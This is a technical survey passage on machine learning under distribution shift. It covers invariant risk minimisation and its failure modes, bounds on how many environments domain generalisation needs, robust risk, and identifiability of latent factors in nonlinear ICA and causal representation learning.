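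In high dimension, making even half of the source safe can take more examples than anyone could collect. If the source is uniform over a ball of radius $5\tau$ in $d$ dimensions, each example makes at most a fraction $5^{-d}$ of it safe. For $d=100$, covering half of the source takes more than $10^{69}$ examples. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a clear separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs in a trained network's representation.

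For a convex support, the safe region is the convex hull of the examples, the smallest convex set that contains them. The hull of $n$ points in a $d$-dimensional ball lies in the union of $n$ balls of half the radius, so it fills at most a fraction $n/2^d$ of the original ball's volume. With a million examples in 100 dimensions, that fraction is less than $10^{-24}$. With as many examples in ten dimensions, the bound is above 1 and rules nothing out, but images that lie near a curved ten-dimensional surface do not have a convex support.

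## Learning from several environments

Training data often come from several environments, such as different hospitals, countries or years, which share some mechanisms and differ in others. If a relation between input and label holds in every environment despite these differences, it seems more likely to hold in a new environment than a relation that varies. A learner can look for such stable relations even when it has no data from the target environment.

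*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most cows in its training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the network relies on the colour of the background and fails on a cow on a beach. Photographs from Ireland alone would not reveal the problem, but adding photographs from India, where many cows walk through city streets, would. This is because the relation between background and label differs between the two countries, while the relation between the animal's shape and the label stays the same.

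The idea comes from causal inference. An intervention changes the mechanisms that produce some of the variables. As long as it does not change the mechanism that produces the label from its direct causes, a predictor that uses only those causes remains correct.

### Invariant risk minimisation

A representation $g$ is invariant over a set of environments if a single classifier $v$ on top of it is optimal in all of them. Then $v(g(x))$ is an invariant predictor. For squared and logistic loss, invariance means the average label given $g(x)=z$ is the same in every environment where $z$ occurs.

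Arjovsky and colleagues turned this definition into a training objective in 2019, called invariant risk minimisation (IRM). With $L_e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, it is

$$\min_{g,v}\sum_e L_e(v\circ g)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v\in\arg\min_{v'}L_e(v'\circ g)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

Suppose a crude shape detector is right about 75% of the time in every country, while the background indicates the right animal in 90% of the photographs from one country and 80% of those from another. Ordinary training on the pooled data produces a classifier that relies on the background, since that gives the fewest mistakes. In a third country, where the background is right only 10% of the time, this classifier is wrong 90% of the time. The IRM constraint excludes the background because the best way to use it differs between the first two countries. Shape and constant predictions both satisfy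 the constraint, but shape has the lower loss, so IRM selects it and has an error of about 25% in every country.

The constraint contains a separate minimisation for each environment, which makes the problem hard to solve. In practice $v$ is linear, and a penalty on the gradient replaces the constraint:

$$\min_{g,v}\sum_e\Big[L_e(v\circ g)+\nu\,\big\|\nabla_v L_e(v\circ g)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The gradient is zero when $v$ is optimal for environment $e$, so a large weight $\nu$ pushes the solution towards invariance.

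### A thousand spurious dimensions

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many environments this requires in a simple model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Invariant features follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$, the same in every environment. The $d_e$ environmental features, which are spurious, such as those of the background, have mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, both of which change between environments. The observation is an injective function of both groups of features.

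Suppose this function is linear and the learner has unlimited data from $E$ environments. Except in degenerate cases, if $E>d_e$, every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint and has a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features. If $E\le d_e$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor. IRM therefore recovers the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more environments than spurious dimensions.

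The proof looks for a misleading direction $p$ of length 1 among the spurious features. The best weight on the combination $p\cdot z_e$ is $2\,p\cdot\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$, so the direction looks invariant if

$$p\cdot\mu_e=\tilde\mu\,\sigma_e^2\quad\text{for every training environment } e,$$

with the same $\tilde\mu$ throughout. These are $E$ linear equations in $d_e$ unknowns, and they have a solution whenever $E\le d_e$ and the means are independent.

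With 1,000 spurious dimensions, exact recovery takes 1,001 environments. Suppose there are only ten, cows and camels are equally common, and the shape features alone give an error of 10%. Each of the 1,000 background features is almost useless by itself because its mean is only 0.2 standard deviations from zero. The sign of that mean depends on the animal and the environment, and the sign patterns of the ten environments are uncorrelated. Averaging the ten patterns gives a direction along which the means for cows and camels are each two standard deviations from zero, on opposite sides, in all ten environments.

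A predictor that uses only this direction has a training error of 2.3% and satisfies the IRM constraint. In an eleventh environment whose pattern is uncorrelated with the other ten, it is wrong half of the time. IRM instead yields a predictor that combines the direction with the shape features, which lowers the training error to 0.9%. This combined predictor has an error of about 24% in the eleventh environment, while a predictor that uses only shape would still have an error of 10%.

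Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such a purely spurious predictor beats the invariant one in every environment where $\sigma_e\tilde\mu$ exceeds $\|\mu_c\|/\sigma_c$, provided the labels are not too unbalanced. In the example this holds for up to 24 environments. In their toy simulations it held for many more, with a limit on the order of $d_e-d_c$, where $d_c$ is the number of invariant features.

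The threshold of 1,001 environments is for exact recovery, but misleading patterns can become much less harmful well before that number is reached. With 1,000 environments and uncorrelated patterns, the one remaining misleading direction lowers the training error only from 10% to 9.7%. But the predictor could still fail in a new environment where the effect is strong and reversed. The threshold is also lower than Arjovsky and colleagues' earlier sufficient condition, which grows with the dimension of the raw input. For an image of 27,648 values and a representation of rank 10, that condition is met only with about 30,400 environments.

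### Non-linear features

If the observation is a non-linear function of the features, extra environments no longer remove misleading solutions one at a time. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features inside a ball around the mean of each class in each training environment. Each ball is large enough to contain nearly all of that class's examples from that environment. Outside the balls, the representation keeps the spurious features, and the predictor behaves like one trained in the ordinary way on pooled data.

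In high dimensions, almost all training inputs fall inside the balls. With 1,000 spurious dimensions of unit variance and a suitable radius, the share outside is below $10^{-54}$. The IRM penalty is therefore practically zero, and no one could distinguish this predictor from the invariant one using a realistic sample. In a distant environment, nearly all inputs fall outside the balls. If the spurious correlations there are reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on more than 97% of inputs.

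With the theorem's constants, the new means must be very distant from the training means. With ten environments and the same radius, the bound guarantees that 99% of the new inputs fall outside the balls only when the new means are about 124 away from each training mean, or 3.9 standard deviations per feature. The theorem shows that a bad solution exists, but not that training finds it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorise them.

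### When invariance picks a worse predictor

Failures also occur with two yes/no features, even when the training distributions are known exactly. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, the shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. The predictions are numbers between $-1$ and 1, and the table gives half the mean squared error.

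| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooled training | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with any classifier $v$ | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with linear $v$ | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical version of IRM, which uses a linear $v$, performs worst of the three trained predictors. Its constraint checks only one weighted average per environment, so errors can cancel. In the first training environment, the average label is 0.946 when shape and colour both indicate $+1$, and 0.385 when the shape indicates $+1$ and the colour $-1$. The linear method predicts 0.956 and 0.294. The first prediction, for the common case, is slightly too high, the second, for the rare case, is too low, and the two errors cancel exactly in the weighted average. More environments do not help if the colour agrees more than 72%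 of the time in all of them.

The problem was milder in trained networks. On handwritten digits coloured red or green, penalised IRM clearly beat ordinary training in the original setting, where colour is the stronger signal, but in the table's setting the two methods did about equally badly in the test environment. Sampling noise can also make IRM fail. When Kamath and colleagues changed the probabilities in another example by at most 0.005 to imitate a finite sample, linear IRM with an exact constraint returned the predictor that is always 0.

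IRM can choose a predictor that is truly invariant but does worse in a new environment than another invariant predictor. In a further example, two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ take the values $-1$, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label is $0.3x_1$ given $x_1$ and $0.3x_2$ given $x_2$. Both expressions are therefore invariant predictors, and no invariant predictor uses both features. The frequency of $x_2=0$, where this feature gives no information, is $1/3+2\theta$, and $\theta$ varies between environments. The loss is 0.47 for the first predictor and $0.47+0.09\,\theta$ for the second. If $\theta$ is negative in all training environments, IRM chooses the second predictor, which is worse in any new environment with positive $\theta$. The difference in loss is at most 0.03 here, but more data from the same environments would not correct the choice.

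Requiring the joint distribution of label and representation to be the same in every environment would also make the loss the same. But this requirement fails whenever label frequencies differ between environments, as does matching representations in domain adaptation.

Kamath and colleagues also prove that two environments can be enough. If there are finitely many possible inputs, the probabilities depend on the environment through an analytic function (one that equals a power series near every point), and $v$ is unrestricted, then almost any two environments have the same invariant predictors as the whole family. Finitely many inputs allow only finitely many groupings into a representation, and a bad grouping looks invariant in two environments only by coincidence. The linear model needs 1,001 environments because it has a continuum of directions, so for any small set of environments, some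 bad direction fits them all. If the probabilities are merely continuous in the environment, even infinitely many environments may not be enough, because the probabilities can behave differently outside the range those environments cover.

### The search is NP-hard

An invariant predictor that the data determine may still be out of reach of any fast algorithm. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, study linear regression on $d$ observed variables in two environments. For a subset $S$ of the variables, let $\beta^{(e,S)}$ be the least-squares coefficients in environment $e$ when the regression uses only $S$. The question is whether some non-empty $S$ satisfies

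$$\beta^{(1,S)}=\beta^{(2,S)}\neq0.$$

The input to the problem consists of the exact covariances, so sampling error plays no part.

Checking one subset takes a little matrix algebra, but four variables have 15 non-empty subsets and a hundred have about $10^{30}$. Gu and colleagues prove that the question is NP-hard by translating 3SAT into it. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three terms each. A fast algorithm for 3SAT would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe no fast algorithm for 3SAT exists.

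The problem remains hard even when it has one identifiable answer instead of many competing ones. Gu and colleagues consider the case with a maximum invariant set, where adding any variable that improves the set's predictions makes the coefficients differ between environments. They show that the problem is still NP-hard under randomised reductions, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP. With exhaustive search, an existing estimator needs no more data than ordinary regression, up to constants, so the only obstacle here is computing time.

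The theorem concerns the worst case of choosing among observed variables, so it doesn't directly cover networks that learn their own features. It still holds under several simplifying assumptions, including that covariance matrices have only a few non-zero entries per row and that every non-invariant choice of variables shows large differences between environments.

Gu and colleagues propose a compromise that adds a penalty to least squares on the pooled data:

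$$\min_\beta\ \frac1E\sum_e\mathbb E_e\big[(y-\beta\cdot x)^2\big]+\gamma\sum_{j=1}^d w_j|\beta_j|.$$

The weight $w_j$ is large if including variable $j$ can make the predictions vary a lot between environments. Computing the weights takes a limited search, whose size the user sets. This search is enough to find the causal predictor if the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure. Smaller values of $\gamma$ keep some of the spurious variables, which can be useful. For example, if 95% and 70% of the cows stand on grass in the two training environments, a predictor that ignores the background loses accuracy in any environment where more than 50% of them do.

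### Environments drawn at random

The counts above are for guarantees that cover every possible new environment. Weaker guarantees, which only require the learner to do well in most environments, are possible if training and test environments are independent random draws from one distribution.

Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2022), in *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*, show the benefit of this with a chain of $n$ variables. The first variable always equals 1. In each environment, each of the others copies its predecessor unless an intervention sets it to 0, which happens with probability 1/2. The label copies the last variable, so the coefficient relating the first variable to the label is 0 if there is any intervention and 1 if there is none. A learner that has seen only environments with interventions could therefore mistake the relation for a stable one with coefficient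 0. For $n=21$, only about one environment in a million has no intervention, so the learner would need about a million environments to rule out the mistake, but the mistake would also matter in only about one new environment in a million.

Their theorem covers linear causal models with $n$ variables besides the label and representations that select among these variables. A representation counts as approximately invariant if the gradient of the loss stays below $\epsilon$ for one fixed classifier on top. With probability $1-\delta$, all representations that are approximately invariant in the training environments remain so in a new one, except for a share $\delta'$ of new environments, if the number of training environments is of the order of

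$$\frac{n^4+\log(1/\delta)}{\delta'}.$$

The proof treats each environment as a single example and each representation as a classifier that labels environments by whether the representation is invariant there. The VC dimension of these classifiers is at most of order $n^4$, and applying the standard learning bound completes the proof.

With the constant set to 1, ten variables, $\delta=0.05$ and $\delta'=0.1$, the formula gives about 100,000 environments. If every intervention only fixes the values of the same three variables, $n$ drops out of the formula and about 840 environments are enough. In a simulation with seven variables and at most 20 training environments, most of the approximately invariant subsets remained approximately invariant in a large share of 100 new environments. The bound may therefore be far too pessimistic. It also gives no guarantee about prediction error, because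 an invariant representation can still predict badly.

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) bounds the error directly, without using invariance. It assumes only that some predictor in the hypothesis class has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ in every environment. The learner must find a predictor whose error exceeds $\tau$ in at most a fraction $\gamma$ of environments.

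The number of environments this takes depends on the domain shattering dimension $D$, which is the size of the largest set of environments that the class of predictors shatters. The class shatters a set if, for every way of dividing the set into two groups, some predictor in the class has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ in every environment in the first group and above $\tau$ in every environment in the second. To shatter a set of two hospitals, for example, the class must contain a predictor that works in both, one that works only in the first, one that works only in the second, and one that works in neither.

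Ordinary pooled training can fail at this task. If one predictor has an error of 0.3 in every environment and another has 0 in half of them and 0.5 in the rest, pooled training picks the second, which has the lower average. Dwork and colleagues instead choose the predictor whose largest error over the training environments is smallest. With probability $1-\delta$, this method fails in a share of new environments of at most the order of

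$$\frac{D\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is now the number of training environments, each with enough data to estimate errors precisely.

They also prove a lower bound of order $(D+\log(1/\delta))/n$, for a slightly stricter error threshold and a family with a few added environments. The added environments are necessary because a family can have a high dimension and still be easy to learn. For example, if the inputs of different environments never overlap and the family is known, a single predictor may be best in all of them, and the learner can choose it without any data. With $D=10$, $\gamma=\delta=0.05$ and constants of 1, the lower bound corresponds to 260 environments and the upper bound to about 20,000, so neither gives a guarantee for a detector trained on slides from three hospitals.

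For a hypothesis class of VC dimension $V$, the domain shattering dimension is at most on the order of $V\log(1/\alpha)$. Every class that is learnable from one distribution is therefore learnable in this setting too, although for a large network this bound may far exceed the number of environments available. If the environments are similar enough, $D$ is only 1.

### When the data leave the risk undetermined

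Often the environments are few, and the next one may change something that none of them changed. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask for the best possible guarantee in that situation. In their linear model,

$$x=A_e+\eta,\qquad y=\beta^*\cdot x+\xi,$$

the shift $A_e$ differs between environments, while $\beta^*$ and the distribution of the noise $(\eta,\xi)$ stay the same. Hidden common causes can make $\eta$ and $\xi$ correlated, so ordinary regression does not recover $\beta^*$.

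The robust risk of a predictor is its largest mean squared error over all permitted test shifts. Computing it requires knowing $\beta^*$ in the directions of those shifts, but the training data determine $\beta^*$ only in directions in which the environments themselves shifted. If test shifts can occur in other directions, many parameters fit the data equally well, and each gives a different robust risk. Kostin and colleagues define the worst-case robust risk as the largest robust risk over this set of parameters. Its minimum over all predictors is the lowest robust risk that any method can guarantee.

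Their formula for a linear predictor with coefficients $\beta$ is

$$\gamma'\big(C_{\mathrm{ker}}+\|R^\top\beta\|\big)^2+\gamma\,(\beta^S-\beta)^\top M\,(\beta^S-\beta)+\mathcal R_0(\beta).$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ limit the squared size of shifts in seen and unseen directions, respectively. The matrix $M$ describes the seen shifts, and the columns of $R$ are the unseen directions. The data determine the part $\beta^S$ of $\beta^*$, and $C_{\mathrm{ker}}$ is the largest possible length of the rest. The term $\mathcal R_0$ is the error in an unshifted training environment.

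Suppose one gene's activity predicts another's with a slope of 0.8, each measured in units of its standard deviation, and no training experiment has manipulated the first gene. The true causal effect could be anything between $-1$ and 1, with a common cause accounting for any difference from 0.8. A test experiment then shifts the first gene's activity by 2. If the true effect is $-1$, regression predicts a rise of 1.6 in the second gene's activity, but it falls by 2, which adds $3.6^2\approx13$ to the squared error. Ignoring the first gene adds at most 4.64, and no linear predictor has a better worst case. But if the true effect is 0.8, regression adds nothing and ignoring the gene adds 3.2.

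In general, the best predictor uses the unseen directions when the possible shift is small and stops using them once $\gamma'$ passes a threshold. Beyond that threshold, its worst-case risk grows as $C_{\mathrm{ker}}^2\gamma'$. Kostin and colleagues compare this with ordinary least squares and with anchor regression, a method that protects against larger shifts in the directions already seen. The risk of both grows faster, as $(C_{\mathrm{ker}}+c)^2\gamma'$, where $c$ is positive unless hidden causes do not matter in the unseen directions. These results all require an upper limit on the size of $\beta^*$. This limit cannot be determined from the training data, and without it the worst-case risk can be infinite.

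Simulations with normally distributed data agreed with the theory. As test shifts grew along directions seen in training, the risk of anchor regression levelled off, while that of least squares kept rising. Along unseen directions, the risk of every method rose linearly, but much more steeply for anchor regression and least squares than for the new predictor, whose risk stayed close to the theoretical minimum.

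The test on real data used gene activity measurements from single cells. For each of 28 genes, the three most strongly correlated genes served as inputs. The methods trained on undisturbed cells and cells in which one input gene had been switched off, and some of the test cells had a different input gene switched off. Anchor regression and a related method performed best when the test included only the intervention seen in training. As the share of unseen interventions grew, the existing methods fell further behind the new predictor, even though real genes may not follow its linear model.

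## Recovering latent factors from observations

Methods that search for stable relations across environments work best on meaningful variables, such as an animal's shape or a gene's activity. An image provides only pixels, and a change in lighting alters nearly all of them. To use the fact that only the lighting has changed, a learner must first recover lighting as a separate variable.

The standard model has $d$ latent factors $z=(z_1,\dots,z_d)$ and a mixing function $f$ that turns them into the observation:

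$$x=f(z),\qquad p(z)=\prod_{i=1}^d p_i(z_i).$$

The mixing function is smooth and invertible, so each observation corresponds to exactly one combination of factor values. The product form means the factors are independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for a function $g$ that makes the coordinates of $g(x)$ independent, with the aim of recovering the true factors.

### Linear mixtures

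*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with a party at which several microphones record different mixtures of the same voices. ICA works if the mixing is linear, $x=Az$ with an invertible matrix $A$, and at most one factor is Gaussian. The data then determine every factor up to order and scale.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a short proof for factors with finite variance and smooth densities. Suppose that $z$ and $z'=Bz$ both have independent coordinates, all scaled to variance 1. Then $B$ is an orthogonal matrix, which means a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Because the coordinates of $z'$ are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of functions of one coordinate each, and its mixed second derivatives are zero.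 In matrix form,

$$B\,\mathrm{diag}(s_1,\dots,s_d)\,B^\top=\text{a diagonal matrix},\qquad s_i=(\log p_i)''(z_i).$$

The columns of $B$ are therefore eigenvectors of a diagonal matrix with eigenvalues $s_i$. If the $s_i$ all differ, these eigenvectors can only be the coordinate axes, so $B$ can only reorder the factors and flip their signs. For a non-Gaussian factor, $s_i$ varies with $z_i$, so the values all differ at some point. For a Gaussian factor with variance 1, $s_i$ is always $-1$. With one such factor the eigenvalues can still all differ, but two have equal eigenvalues everywhere, and any rotation of the pair fits the data equally well.

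### Why independence is not enough for non-linear mixtures

If $f$ can be any smooth invertible function, independence no longer singles out the true factors. Hyvärinen and Pajunen established this in 1999, building on a construction that Darmois had published about half a century earlier. Take two observed variables and define

$$v(x_1,x_2)=\Pr[X_2\le x_2\mid X_1=x_1].$$

$v$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for every value of $x_1$, so it is independent of $x_1$. The raw variable $x_1$ can therefore be mistaken for a latent factor, with $v$ as the other factor. The same is true after any smooth invertible transformation of the two variables, so practically any variable can be mistaken for a factor.

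Another counterexample starts from the true factors. Let $z_1$ be an animal's size and $z_2$ the brightness of the light, both uniform between 0 and 1 and independent. With $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function, convert them to Gaussians, rotate by 45 degrees and convert back:

$$a_i=\Phi^{-1}(z_i),\qquad b_1=\frac{a_1-a_2}{\sqrt2},\quad b_2=\frac{a_1+a_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_i'=\Phi(b_i).$$

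The point $(0.9,\,0.5)$ becomes $(1.28,\,0)$, then $(0.91,\,0.91)$ and finally about $(0.82,\,0.82)$. A rotation does not change the distribution of two independent standard Gaussians, so $z_1'$ and $z_2'$ are again independent and uniform. A mixing function that first undoes these steps and then applies $f$ generates the same images from $z'$ as $f$ does from $z$, so no number of images can show whether $z$ or $z'$ is the true pair.

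The difference matters when one true factor shifts. Suppose the label is 1 if the size $z_1$ exceeds 0.5. An engineer who expects the light to change wants a predictor that uses only the size. This predictor makes no mistakes if she has the true factors, but with the false ones she might take $z_2'$ for the size and predict 1 when it exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when $z_1+z_2>1$. That rule is wrong on 25% of the source images, and on 40% of the target images if they are all bright, with $z_2$ uniform between 0.8 and 1.

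Together, the false factors contain all the information. The rule $z_1'+z_2'>1$ reproduces the label exactly, and a predictor that uses it is unaffected by the shift. The harm comes from treating the false factors separately, for example by discarding the one that supposedly represents the light.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) states the general theorem that, for any two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the factors' distribution and make every new factor depend on every old one almost everywhere. A method that recovers the true factors from images alone must therefore fail to recover those of another model that generates the same distribution of images.

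The theorem is about arbitrary generative models, and the paper allows that real data may have structure that a method can exploit. To test whether existing methods do so, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models using six variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. The random seed and tuning parameters affected how well the models recovered the factors more than the choice of method did, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors. They also found no evidence that better-separated factors reduced the number of examples needed for later tasks.

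### Time segments and class labels

In the example with the bright images, the shift makes the false factors detectable. The scores $b_1$ and $b_2$ are independent in the source but have a correlation of 0.64 in the target. A learner that sees data under several conditions can reject such explanations.

Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a theorem of this kind for a time series divided into segments. It assumes that

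- the same smooth invertible mixing function applies in every segment;
- within segment $t$ the factors are independent, with densities proportional to $\exp\big(r_i(z_i)+\lambda_{t,i}\,q_i(z_i)\big)$, where only the numbers $\lambda_{t,i}$ change between segments;
- the learner knows which segment each observation comes from;
- the matrix of differences $\lambda_{t,i}-\lambda_{0,i}$ has rank $d$, which requires at least $d+1$ segments.

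The data then determine the transformed factors $q_1(z_1),\dots,q_d(z_d)$ up to an invertible linear map. If the factors are also independent when all segments are pooled, linear ICA recovers this map up to order and scale.

The proof compares the density of an observation in segment $t$ with its density in segment 0. Each density contains the determinant of the unknown Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, but the determinant is the same in both and cancels:

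$$\log\frac{p_t(x)}{p_0(x)}=\sum_{i=1}^d(\lambda_{t,i}-\lambda_{0,i})\,q_i(z_i)+\text{constant}.$$

The left-hand side depends only on the distribution of the data, so two models that fit the data must give the same right-hand side. With $d$ independent equations of this form, the $q_i$ of one model can be written as linear combinations of the $q_i$ of the other.

The segment index can be a class label, a country or a patient's identity, as long as it changes the distributions of the factors in the required way. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) extend the result to noisy observations with more dimensions than factors, and do not require the factors to be independent in the pooled data. They find that the linear map usually reduces to a reordering unless, roughly speaking, only the means of the factors change. This exception is necessary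 because rotating independent Gaussians with fixed equal variances and changing means produces Gaussians of the same kind. If the variances change instead, a rotation generally creates correlations in some segment, so the error can be detected. In that case $q_i(z_i)=z_i^2$, so the theorem guarantees recovery of the factors' squares but not their signs.

Ten class labels satisfy the rank condition for at most nine factors. If both the mean and the variance of each factor change, there are two functions to solve for per factor, so ten labels are enough for only four factors. The factors must also be independent within each class. For example, grass and sunshine would have to occur independently in photographs of cows, which is doubtful. For time series, other theorems use each factor's dependence on its own past instead of changes between segments. A second view of the same scene, such as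 a caption, can also serve as the additional variable.

### Interventions on causally related factors

Factors often influence one another. The height of the sun affects the length of a shadow, so the two are dependent in any ordinary set of photographs. Causal representation learning tries to recover such factors and the causal graph that connects them. A perfect intervention on a factor replaces its usual mechanism with a random draw that ignores its causes. In an artificial scene, a programmer can do this by choosing the shadow's length at random, regardless of the sun's height.

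*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves a theorem for two causally related factors. The learner has data from three environments, one with no intervention and two that each have a perfect intervention on a different factor, but does not know which factor each intervention affected. The data determine the direction of causation and, up to order and invertible rescaling, both factors. This result requires that the densities are smooth and have full support, that each intervention changes its factor's distribution, and that no finely tuned coincidence hides the change. Interventional data alone cannot reduce the ambiguity in order and scaling.

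If the learner does know the targets, a few lines are enough to see why three environments suffice. Let $z_1$ cause $z_2$, and let $\tilde p_1$ be the density from which the intervention on $z_1$ draws. Comparing the environment without intervention to this one gives

$$\frac{p(z_1)\,p(z_2\mid z_1)}{\tilde p_1(z_1)\,p(z_2\mid z_1)}=\frac{p(z_1)}{\tilde p_1(z_1)}.$$

The Jacobian again cancels, so this is also the ratio of the observation's densities. If the ratio always rises or always falls with $z_1$, it determines $z_1$ up to rescaling. In the environment with an intervention on $z_2$, the two factors are independent, so applying Darmois's construction to the remaining variation in the observation at each value of $z_1$ recovers $z_2$ up to rescaling. The construction avoids the false factors it gave earlier because it now starts from $z_1$, a true factor, instead of an arbitrary variable.

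A similar argument applies to any number of factors if the learner has two different perfect interventions on each factor and knows which environments form a pair. The ratio of the two densities in a pair depends only on the factor that both interventions changed. If this ratio always rises or always falls as the factor increases, the learner can recover the factor from the pair. Ten factors then need 20 environments, compared with 11 in a design with one intervention per factor and one undisturbed environment.

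The type of intervention matters as much as the number. If an intervention only weakens the sun's influence on the shadow, the ratio also depends on the sun, and the argument no longer isolates the shadow. A change of hospital is even further from a perfect intervention on a single factor. A new hospital may have a different scanner, stain and patient population all at once, and none of these changes is a perfect intervention.

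### Restrictions on the mixing function

The remaining approach keeps a single distribution of images and allows fewer mixing functions. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, prove the strongest such result in their paper for conformal maps, which preserve angles locally. At every point, the Jacobian of a conformal map is an orthogonal matrix times a number:

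$$J_f(z)=\lambda(z)\,O(z).$$

Suppose there are at least three independent factors, at most one of them Gaussian, and each has a positive, twice continuously differentiable density on some interval. If two conformal mixing functions applied to such factors generate the same data, the two sets of factors are the same up to order, sign, a shift and one common scale. A corollary also allows a separate non-linear rescaling of each factor.

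The map from one set of factors to the other is also conformal. By Liouville's theorem, a conformal map of a space with three or more dimensions can only combine shifts, rotations, scalings and inversions, which send $z$ to $z/\|z\|^2$. Once one excludes inversions, the map is linear apart from a shift, and, as in linear ICA, non-Gaussian factors rule out unwanted rotations. Two dimensions allow far more conformal maps, but Buchholz and colleagues prove identifiability there too if each factor has a bounded range and its density on that range is bounded above and away from zero.

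A larger class contains the maps whose Jacobian has orthogonal columns. Changing one factor then moves the observation at right angles to the movement caused by any other factor, though the sizes of these movements may differ. Gresele and colleagues proposed this condition because the causes of an observation should not be finely tuned to one another. For example, guests at a party do not choose their seats to suit the microphones recording them.

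The condition excludes many false explanations. Suppose an observation directly shows the size and brightness from the earlier example, so $f(z)=z$. At the point $(0.9,\,0.5)$, changes in the false factors $z_1'$ and $z_2'$ move the observation in directions about 133 degrees apart instead of 90.

For general orthogonal maps, however, Buchholz and colleagues prove only local identifiability, which means roughly that gradually deforming the true solution cannot lead to a false one. A false solution far from the true one remains possible. Volume-preserving maps are not even locally identifiable, because the 45-degree construction preserves area on the square of uniform factors and still does so when the angle is made arbitrarily small.

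### Does orthogonality overturn the impossibility result?

In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) claim identifiability for general non-linear mixing functions with orthogonal Jacobian columns, and write that this "directly challenges the widely accepted impossibility result". Their first proposition assumes that the factors are independent and that at most one is Gaussian. The second permits dependent factors if they have bounded ranges and every combination of values can occur.

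Neither proposition contradicts the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which allows every mixing function, because the propositions exclude the functions that the counterexamples depend on. Simon and colleagues acknowledge in their problem statement that identifiability fails without further constraints.

They also add constraints beyond orthogonality. The mixing function must be real-analytic, so that its behaviour near one point determines it everywhere, and it must behave regularly at the ends of each factor's range. A further condition applies to pairs of models that fit the same data. Let $R$ be the matrix that relates the directions in which the two models' factors move the observation. Wherever all derivatives of $R$ in single factors are zero, its mixed derivatives must be zero too. The motivation is that varying several factors together should not reveal interactions that are absent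 when each is varied alone.

Much of the proof depends on this last condition. When the factors fill a box, orthogonality and regularity force $R$ to be constant along the edges, so its single-factor derivatives vanish at the corners. The extra condition makes the mixed derivatives vanish there too, and analyticity then makes $R$ constant everywhere. The two models therefore differ only in the order and scaling of their factors.

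Without the condition on pairs, the second proposition is false. Simon and colleagues discuss the position of a ball on a field, and a square field provides a counterexample. Let $x$ and $y$ be its usual coordinates, from 0 to 1, and define

$$v=y+0.2\cos(\pi x)\sin(\pi y).$$

The coordinate $u$ is the value of $x$ where the path of steepest descent of $v$ from the ball's position meets the bottom edge. This path crosses the lines of constant $v$ at right angles, so changing $u$ alone moves the ball perpendicular to the direction it moves when $v$ alone changes. Both coordinates are analytic and regular at the boundary, and every combination of $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1 occurs. But $v$ mixes the original coordinates, since at $y=0.5$ it is 0.64 for $x=0.25$ and 0.36 for $x=0.75$.

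The condition on pairs prevents $(x,y)$ and $(u,v)$ from belonging to the same class of models, but a class built around either one satisfies it, so the choice of class, not the data, determines the answer. For pairs of models that satisfy all the other assumptions of the second proposition, the condition holds exactly when the models already agree up to order and rescaling, which is what the proposition is meant to prove.

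An earlier theorem on factors that fill a box had a similar problem. Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning*, refuted it by rotating the points inside a disc in the middle of a square, by an angle that depends on their distance from the centre. This preserves the square but mixes the factors. A revised version of the theorem added an assumption about the relation between two representations, but Ghosh and colleagues objected that it was unclear what the assumption meant for the process that generates the data, or whether anyone could test it.

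The ball is not generally a counterexample when the factors are independent, but the proof of the first proposition uses the same condition on pairs. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) described global identifiability under orthogonality alone as unresolved, and the 2026 proof does not settle it.

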